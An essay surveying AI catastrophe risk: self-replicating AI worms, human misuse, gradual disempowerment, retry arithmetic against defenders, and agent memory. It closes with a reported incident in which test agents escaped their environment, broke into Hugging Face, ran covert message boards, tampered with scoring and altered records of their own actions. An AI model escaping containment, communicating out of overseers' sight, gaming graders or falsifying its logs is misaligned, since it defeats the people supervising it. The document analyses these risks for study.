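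### Computer worms and invasive species

*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), Engadget's coverage of Anthropic's warning, ran under a headline that called the threat "less novel than it seems." Computer worms have spread without anyone's control for decades. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* counts it among the disasters that led to modern security rules. NotPetya, a program with no intelligence, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage by a US government estimate, ten times California's threshold.

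Worms can also be very hard to get rid of. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a widespread piece of malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) suggests a biological comparison. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in the Australian state of Victoria, where they had plenty to eat and few enemies. Within decades they had overrun much of the continent. They ruined a great deal of farmland without a plan, and fences, poison and hunting failed to remove them. A virus introduced in 1950 killed most of them, but the survivors' descendants became more resistant, so d in the growth condition jumped and then fell again.

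No computer worm has ended a society, and neither did the rabbits introduced to Australia. Diseases have been the deadliest of the simple things that spread. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and about a million people died in the famine that followed, because so many depended on one crop and relief was inadequate. Smallpox helped to destroy whole societies in the Americas. But a virus that infects people harms them directly, whereas a program can kill only through something people rely on, such as a hospital's computers or an electricity grid.

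An AI replicator would have both advantages and disadvantages compared with an ordinary worm. It could look for a new way into a machine after the owners had repaired the first flaw, whereas an ordinary worm usually stops when its built-in methods no longer work. Researchers at CleverHans describe an experimental AI worm that takes over computing power as it spreads and uses it to reason about the next machine. But a program that carries a language model is much larger than an ordinary worm and uses much more computing power, so it should be easier to notice. It can also make mistakes at every step. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the overall success rate of a full attack by one research worm at about 37%. It also predicts that attackers and defenders will settle into something like an ecosystem, with AI agents surviving in whatever niches they can find.

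### What a spreading population could do

Spreading is not itself a catastrophe. A million copies that did nothing but look for new computers would waste electricity and require a lot of expensive repairs. They would do worse only if they pursued an aim that harmed people or had side effects serious enough to do so.

Some kinds of harm require little ability once an attacker controls the computers. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. One attack that year made several of the world's most popular sites unreachable for hours. An AI population could do the same with very modest ability, and might reach California's threshold if it attacked payment systems or hospitals for long enough.

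It is hard to see how a system running on a million television boxes could cause harms that require planning, such as seizing a government, let alone extinction. Grouped in fifteens like Anthropic's, the boxes would produce about as many tokens a day as 9,000 people think in a working day. The copies would be rather unreliable, with the ability of a small model and slow connections between them, and they would have to spend part of their time keeping the system running. They would be far fewer and less capable than the hundreds of millions of skilled copies in Karnofsky's argument.

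But the population's ability can rise above that level. An agent that rents its model or downloads an open one can switch to a better model when somebody releases one, without doing any research itself. It needs only enough skill to survive until then. A mediocre system that spread in 2027 might therefore be running on a much better model in 2029. This is the best argument for worrying about replicators that can't do much harm when they first appear.

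The argument that a spreading agent could improve by switching to newer models has two weaknesses. Defenders would get the better models too, and would probably have more computers to run them on. A new model would also have to accept the old agent's instructions, which some models might recognise and refuse. The refusals in Palisade's tests were inconsistent, but if half the population were lost at every upgrade, the rest would have to spread faster to replace them.

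Selection could also favour fairly harmless replicators. A copy that empties a bank account attracts the police, while one that quietly uses a little spare computing power may run for years. If conspicuous copies disappear sooner, most of the remaining population will be quiet ones. A strategic system might stay quiet until it had spread widely enough to strike, but it would need to keep its copies following the same plan and judge the right moment, both of which are much harder than copying files. An organised attack by the whole population would also show defenders where the copies were.

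## The view that weaker systems are enough when people direct or depend on them

An AI system that spreads on its own has to find computers to run on and stick to an aim, but people can do both for it. A terrorist group or a government that already wants to cause harm can supply the aim, the patience, the money and the physical work, and use AI only for what its members can't do themselves. Harm could also happen without anyone wanting it, if people hand AI systems so many decisions that they eventually can't take back control. In both cases, the system needs neither a plan of its own nor any skill at hiding.

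### People who supply the aim and the patience

An influential argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concerns AI systems that are exceptionally good at tasks that bring power, can make and carry out plans, and accurately understand what gaining power would achieve. But one system need not have all three abilities to help cause a catastrophe, because a person can supply some of them. For example, a person may plan well and understand what power would achieve, but be unable to write the malicious software an attack requires. An AI system that can write it makes the attack possible, although the system would be harmless alone.

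Suppose that a harm requires several abilities, and that the minimum level of ability i is rᵢ. The person has level hᵢ and the AI system has level aᵢ. Together they have the necessary abilities if

max(hᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for every ability i

An AI system directed by a person needs the minimum capability only in the areas where that person falls short. A government with its own laboratories and scientists may need help in one area, while a lone amateur may need it in a dozen. The same model could therefore be useless to the amateur but dangerous when the government uses it.

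Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is an extreme example of this division of labour. It damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but it had no aims and understood nothing. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, supplied the purpose, years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the target.

AI could also replace some of the people in a plot. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one motivated person with AI assistance might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. A smaller group is harder to detect. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody does is about 60% with ten accomplices and about 90% with two.

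Human direction has disadvantages for an attacker, though. One person can supervise only a limited number of agents, and has to buy equipment, meet people and travel, all of which leave traces that police know how to look for. The company that supplies the model can also refuse requests or close the account, unless the attacker is using a model whose weights anyone can download.

The formula also assumes that people can make full use of a system's abilities. Access to an expert doesn't make a beginner an expert if the beginner can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

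### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no experience of this kind of work, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

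The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance would produce.

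The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

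The novices seem to have got much less from the models than they could offer. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because handling a sample is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

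The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is weaker evidence about other users. A determined person could spend years on the work instead of 156 hours. A trained biologist would be better at spotting bad advice and asking useful follow-up questions, so the result is little evidence of what a government programme could gain from the same models. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, so someone starting from nothing would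 find the work harder.

The models have also changed a great deal. Claude Opus 4, which was used in the trial, rarely produced a working copy in Palisade's replication tests, but Opus 4.6 usually did. Laboratory work requires manual skill that copying software doesn't, so progress there may be slower. But choosing the right materials depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning, and better models should make fewer mistakes at it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

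### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could permanently lose control of their future through "gradual disempowerment", without a terrorist, a rebellious AI or a sudden disaster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect this to happen. AI takes over work and then economic decisions, so people matter less to the economy. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments run by AI become more effective but no longer depend on public participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people lose the ability to change them.

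On this view, institutions look after people partly because they need them. Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that unhappy citizens can strike, vote or rebel, and that a state loses the labour of those it drives away. If AI does the work, the state no longer has that reason to keep people content.

People would voluntarily hand over the decisions to AI, because those who did would outcompete the rest. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that AI may only need to be cheaper or faster than people at a task, not better at it, for this to happen.

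Suppose an insurance company pays a person $40 to assess a claim, and the person is right 95% of the time. An AI system costs $1 and is right 90% of the time. If each mistake costs the company $200, the average cost of a claim is $50 with the person and $21 with the system, so the company saves money by using the worse assessor. If each mistake costs $2,000, the person is cheaper, at $140 per claim compared with $201 for the system. But if customers bear $1,800 of that $2,000, each mistake again costs the company only $200, and it will choose the system.

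A company can therefore delegate a routine decision to an AI system of modest ability, but the complete scenario requires much more capable systems. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI that surpasses human experts in many connected fields, including managing companies and governments. These systems are weaker only in the sense that they don't need a strategy for taking power.

### Harms that accumulate

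In Kulveit's scenario, the institutions may work very well without serving people, whereas the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a future in which they break down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions by ordinary AI systems gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

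Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed public trust, and household devices have become a means of attack. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

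The details are invented, and the final attack still requires considerable ability. The accumulated damage makes the attack much more harmful than it would be in a healthy society, just as flu is more dangerous to someone who already has pneumonia.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those supply chains recovered within a few years.

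Bales explains in more detail how separate harms could make one another worse in a "polycrisis". Unemployment and inequality might cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated cyberattacks might use up the money and attention that other problems need. Rich people might not notice failing public services because they pay for private ones, and disinformation might prevent everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong. A society in that condition would handle any further crisis badly.

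This also affects how capable a system must be to take over deliberately. If governments and companies have already given AI most of the power in society, a group of systems might need to do very little to seize the rest, and a divided society would be slow to stop them. In terms of R(H; P, A, D), delegation increases access and disorder weakens defences, so the required capability falls even if nobody improves the models.

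Bales claims only that this danger is plausible enough to investigate, and sets aside most of AI's benefits, such as better cyberdefence. Some of the harms could also reduce others. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead to strict regulation that prevents several other problems.

### Resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh portray people as too passive, because their accounts include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, such as people organising to protect their jobs and influence. Jedlička expects serious conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers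 did. Europe, China and the United States also have very different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but they are less reassuring about how it would end. The machine-breakers failed to stop the spread of factories. Jedlička also expects people whose living depends on AI to form a powerful group that defends it. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could keep a revolution in check, whereas earlier governments needed the loyalty of many soldiers and police officers to do so.

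### Whether people can take decisions back

People can rely on a machine without losing control to it. A company that lets AI assess insurance claims can go back to human assessors if it can find some and has the right to end the arrangement. That right alone may not be enough, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching back is easier with independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed procedures for the change.

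Skills fade when people don't use them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes workers who become passive supervisors and lose the awareness they need to notice a fault and step in. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing the AI doesn't bring the skills back. The experienced staff may have left with knowledge that nobody wrote down, and those who remain may no longer trust their own judgment.

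*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence becomes irreversible once AI passes a critical level of capability. This happens because people rebuild a skill from what remains of it, so recovery is extremely slow when hardly any is left. In the model, perfectly reliable AI makes people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have to practise. The paper recommends regular "fire drills" in which people work without AI.

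A profession that could grow by 20% a year by training new members would need about four years to recover from half its former size, but about 25 years to recover from 1%. It could therefore recover eventually even from a 99% loss, and would do so faster if people could learn from books, colleagues abroad or AI itself. Whether the loss is irreversible in the model depends on how much of this outside help the model allows.

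People who believe that gradual disempowerment is irreversible need to say when it becomes so. Kasirzadeh's account depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves setting them to later work. Without a threshold, it is hard to tell a society that is losing control from one that merely uses a lot of software. One practical test would be to switch off the AI in a hospital or tax office for a week and see whether the staff could still do the essential work. A failure would not prove that the office had lost control forever, but it would show roughly how hard it would be to regain it.

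Even people who still have the skills and authority to overrule a system may be slow to use them. From 1999, the British Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting program that showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, in cases that used evidence from Horizon. The program had no intelligence, and accountants could have checked its figures, but managers and courts believed it. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to overturn hundreds of the convictions.

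Reversal is harder still if many organisations have to act together. Bales notes that a group that gives up AI while its competitors keep it may lose to them, and that the people with the most power to change the system may be benefiting from it. Companies might then all keep using AI even if each of them were able to go back.

Some readers of Mowshowitz's post suggest that AI systems loyal to their individual users would solve the problem by giving everyone a capable representative. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that this might not be enough. If each country in an arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, and there is little evidence either way.

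### Whether "required capability" still has a meaning

The idea of required capability still applies to deliberate misuse, provided that one says who the user is. A model too weak to help a beginner cause a catastrophe in eight weeks might be more than sufficient to help a team of specialists do so in two years.

Gradual disempowerment fits the idea less well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the AI competency involved in a gradual loss of control as "variable", because the harm comes from many systems and from how much society depends on them. No test of a single model could show that it had reached the dangerous level.

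A system must still reach some level of ability before organisations find it worthwhile to hand over a particular decision, but that level depends on much more than the technology. In the insurance example, the system's ability stayed the same, but the company's choice changed with the cost of a mistake and with who paid it. A law that made the company pay the full $2,000 would keep the human assessor in the job until the system's accuracy rose from 90% to a little over 93%.

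## Whether time and repeated attempts make up for limited skill

How far persistence lowers the capability an AI system needs depends mostly on the consequences of a failure for the system and on whether the next attempt has a real chance of going differently. A success rate of one in a hundred would make a claims assessor useless to an insurance company, but it may be enough for a thief trying to break into the company's network, if failures have no consequences for the thief and there is time for a few hundred attempts.

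### The arithmetic of retries

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A system with a tenth of that success rate would need about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%, and one with a hundredth would need about 30,000. At one attempt a day, 300 attempts take ten months and 30,000 take 82 years, but 100 copies working in parallel could make 30,000 attempts in ten months. By this arithmetic, enough time or copies can make up for any lack of skill, provided the chance of success per attempt isn't zero.

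Defenders change the result a great deal. Let q be the chance that somebody catches the system after a failed attempt and stops it for good. The system gets a second attempt only if the first one fails and nobody catches it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). It is then back where it started, so its chance of eventual success, S, satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) × S

and therefore

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

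If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being caught and stopped (q), the chance that the system ever succeeds (S) is only about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Doubling p to 2% or halving q to 2.5% raises S to about 29%. When p and q are both small, S is close to p / (p + q), so a clumsy system that nobody watches can do as well as a skilled one under close observation.

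Allowing more attempts adds very little here. After 50 attempts, there is a 95% chance that the system has already succeeded or that defenders have stopped it, so it will probably never make the other 250. If the chance of being stopped after a failed attempt (q) remains 5%, the system would need a chance of success per attempt (p) of about 4.8% to have a 50% chance of eventually succeeding, and about 31% to have a 90% chance.

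If an attacker ran ten separate systems, each with a 17% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time, as long as catching one didn't help defenders find the others. But if all ten used the same model and methods, investigators would probably learn what to look for from the first one they caught.

### Plans with many steps

A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the system can make three independent tries at each step, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens one time in a thousand. The whole plan then works about 98% of the time.

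| Chance of completing a step in one try | One try per step | Three tries per step | No limit on tries, but defenders stop the system after 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 98% | 90% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 58% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 7% | 38% |
| 10% | practically zero | practically zero | 0.06% |

A few retries therefore help most when a system is already fairly good at every step. The system with a 50% chance per step could also reach a 98% chance of overall success if it had ten tries at each step and no risk of detection. With the 5% risk of detection, its chance of overall success can't exceed 38%, however many times it tries.

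The three-try figures assume that a failed step leaves everything as it was. If each failure sent the system back to the beginning, the 90% system would complete only about one run in eight.

They also assume that the agent knows when it has failed. Suppose the 90% system notices only half of its failures and unknowingly builds the rest of the plan on the others. If each unnoticed failure ruins the plan, just as being caught by a defender would, the chance of success with three tries per step falls from 98% to about 34%.

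### When another attempt does not help

A 1% success rate can describe two different systems. One might have a 1% chance of breaking into any company's network on each attempt. The other might have a single trick that always works on 1% of networks and never works on the rest. After 300 attempts on one bank, the first system has about a 95% chance of having got in, while the second still has a 1% chance. But if the second system tries its trick once on each of 300 companies, it also has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

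Persistence helps a system much more when it can choose among many targets. It could cause a billion dollars of damage by attacking almost any group of large companies, or many small ones. But a plan to seize a particular government has only one target, and if the system can't carry out an essential part of the plan, further attempts won't help.

Attempts can also share a hidden fault. If there is a 50% chance that a plan rests on a false assumption that would make every attempt fail, and each attempt otherwise has a 1% chance of success, then the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 48%. More attempts cannot raise it above 50%. Running more copies of the same model may not reveal the assumption, since the copies tend to have the same blind spots.

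A failure may also make the next attempt less likely to succeed, because defenders who notice an attempt often strengthen their defenses. Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth of its current value after each failure. Even with unlimited time and no risk of capture, the system's chance of ever succeeding is about 39%. It would do better if it learned from its failures, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly.

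People who try to overthrow a government and fail usually can't try again soon. When only one attempt is possible, persistence can help only with the preparation. A system could rehearse some parts of the plan, collect information and wait for a good moment, but it would still have to succeed on its first attempt.

### What longer tests of hacking found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured what agents gain from working longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests on models released in or before November 2025. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, far more than evaluators usually allow. AISI also gave the agents a tool that compressed their history so they could keep track of more of it.

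The newer models kept improving with larger token budgets, while the older ones gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Earlier models had often levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they were doing and recovered badly from failures. Using extra time well is therefore partly an ability in itself, one that a weak system may lack.

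The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This is a much slower rise than independent attempts would produce. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. But 50 million tokens is enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each, and if those were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time.

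The example illustrates the shortfall and doesn't measure it, but there are good reasons to expect one. Some tasks are beyond the model's ability, and an agent may keep working long after making a mistake it can't recover from. AISI and Irregular saw signs of the second problem. As budgets grew, the cost per success fell at first and then rose again.

Even with AISI's 50-million-token limit, an average run cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If the pattern in the example continued, another 25-fold increase in tokens would raise the success rate to 55%, at about $250 a run. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue that far, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest it may not hold for all software engineering.

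AISI has also tested agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where they must carry out a whole attack. In May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges in the test. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

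If the steps within each attack were independent and equally hard, these results would imply a success rate of about 98% per step on the corporate network and 84% on the industrial system. The industrial attack had fewer steps but was much harder, so the number of steps in a scenario is a poor guide to the ability it requires, though ten attempts is a small sample.

These ranges had no active defenders, so q was zero and a failed attempt only used up tokens. Under those conditions, a model with a 60% success rate would get through the corporate network 94% of the time if it had three attempts. If defenders had a 50% chance of stopping it after each failure, its chance of eventual success would be at most 75%, however many attempts it made. Against the same defenders, its chance on the industrial system would be at most 46%.

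Agents can also sustain long programming work. Clark (2026), who writes the newsletter Import AI, describes a test by Epoch AI and METR in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved a task that the two organizations believed would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251 to run. The models tested could not solve the hardest tasks, but the result suggests that a system can do months of human work in much less time.

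### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

GPT-5's reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figures for the model's time horizon, which was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

Retries might close that gap when failures are largely a matter of chance. If each attempt by GPT-5 at a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes had an independent 50% chance of success, three tries would bring its success rate to 87.5%. But the 50% is an average over many tasks. GPT-5 might always solve half of them and never solve the other half, and then retries would add nothing. The time horizon would be the same in both cases, so on its own it is a poor guide to what a persistent system could do.

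The exact horizons are also uncertain. Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a small change in a model's success rate could greatly change a 25-minute horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she doesn't take the specific number literally, partly because the test has too few very long tasks.

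*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time was much more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had counted only the time people spent on successful attempts. Skilled people need retries too, so a fair comparison should include the time they lose, and accounting for their failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

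### Research and other work without clear answers

Repeated attempts help most when the agent can tell whether each one succeeded. An agent trying a stolen password finds out immediately whether it works. A research idea may look promising for weeks before anyone can tell that it was a bad one, and developers have found it harder to train models on such work than on coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A model also gains little from making many attempts if it can't tell which is best. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

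Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's work, including planning research and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work these two models produced.

In one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating the experiment with the same settings would only have produced more false evidence. The model did not detect its error, and undetected errors of this kind cut the 20-step plan's chance of success from 98% to 34%.

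Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested them in November. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one in a single try.

Agents given plenty of time didn't always use it well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

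According to R&D World, one agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. The other spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Two-thirds of the co-authors surveyed beforehand had said the software around the model might explain a failure. But when the researchers repeated one experiment with different software and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, nearly every kind of failure recurred. Two case studies are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are good evidence that a rerun is not always an independent attempt.

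*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a slightly better result with older models. A group of six AI agents tried four times to write a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue that required AI systems as first authors. Recurring problems in the failures included falling back on whatever was common in the training data and drifting from the plan when the work got difficult. Still, one success in four would be enough for an attacker who needed only one and could discard the failed attempts.

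METR (2026) saw the same contrast between checkable and open-ended work in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, but in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

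A system may sometimes get around poor judgment by choosing a version of the problem that has a clear answer. For example, a system that judges character poorly can still deceive somebody if it can write to 10,000 strangers and wait for replies. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it would find about ten people who believed it. This won't work if the system needs a password that only one careful administrator has, because that person is likely to become more suspicious with every message.

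## Whether learning and shared memory raise what a system can do

Repeated attempts help a system more if it remembers the earlier ones. It can at least avoid methods that failed, and if it shares memory with a system that has already gained access, it may not need to find a way in itself.

After deployment, an AI agent can get better at a task by writing notes for itself, exchanging messages with other agents, or being trained further on what it has done. Notes and messages help only while the agent can still read them, and people can read and delete them too. Messages also let an agent use other agents' discoveries. Copies of one model have the same skills, so they can teach one another little, but one copy may have found a password that the others haven't. Training changes the weights, so every later copy starts with the lesson already learned, and wiping a disk doesn't remove it. However,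 an agent usually depends on its developer for training.

### What experiments on memory have found

Notes can help a model a lot when the same method solves many problems. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave models a running set of notes, called a Dynamic Cheatsheet, to carry from one problem to the next. GPT-4o's success rate on puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24 rose from about 10% to 99% once it had written down a short program that solved them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on a difficult school mathematics competition. Smaller models gained much less, partly because they produced fewer correct solutions worth saving. A system therefore needs some ability before memory helps it much. Epoch AI found that even good models seem to learn little from replaying a complex board game.

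Learning by updating the model's weights is harder. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built a system in which a model writes training material about a passage and then trains on it. The model then answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, up from about 33%. But as it trained on more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

A long memory may also change what an agent is trying to do. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) told agents to pursue one goal in a simulated stock market, then pressured them to pursue another. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. The drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as their context got longer. Achyutha Menon and colleagues (2026) found that newer models mostly resisted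 this pressure, but often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Shuai Shao and colleagues (2025) found that agents could also become less safe as they accumulated memories of their own work, even when no one tried to corrupt them.

These results make it seem less likely that an agent would pursue one fixed aim for years simply because it had a good memory. They are not very reassuring, though, because an agent that drifts from a harmless aim may end up with a harmful one, and may pass it on with its notes.

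### The test that led to the Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents learning from one another happened by accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. It was published on 26 August, the same day as a technical report by OpenAI.

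About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability.

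The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because their flaws can't be used this way, which can be hard to tell in advance. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs had this problem, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

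An agent that can't solve its task and rarely gives up will probably look for some other way to pass. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI had given them more room to reason. Agents that persisted had more time to find a solution, but also more time to start breaking rules.

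Some of this behaviour had begun in training. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

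OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July after heavy use by agents made it crash. The rebuild erased all the messages, but agents had a new message board running within about two days, using a different method. Deleting the messages had not removed whatever the model had learned from its training. The agents may also simply have invented the idea again, as two of them later did with personal mailboxes a few hours apart.

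### How the agents shared their work

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up what became the main message board by creating folders in the software store and using the folder names as messages. Three hours after that agent first asked for help, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

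Within hours, the agents had solved their original problem by working out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would fail them unless they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Their shared memory spread the false belief as efficiently as it spread the flags, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that this work did not improve their scores.

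About ten hours after the first agent started the board, a second agent arrived with the same task but a much larger budget. The first agent sent over its notes so that the second could continue the research. The second agent then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the second agent.

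Different groups of agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring, and alter the records of their own actions. They altered records mainly to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators found small-scale examples of this tampering in about 7% of the transcripts. Other agents looked for ways to reach the internet or maintained shared tools.

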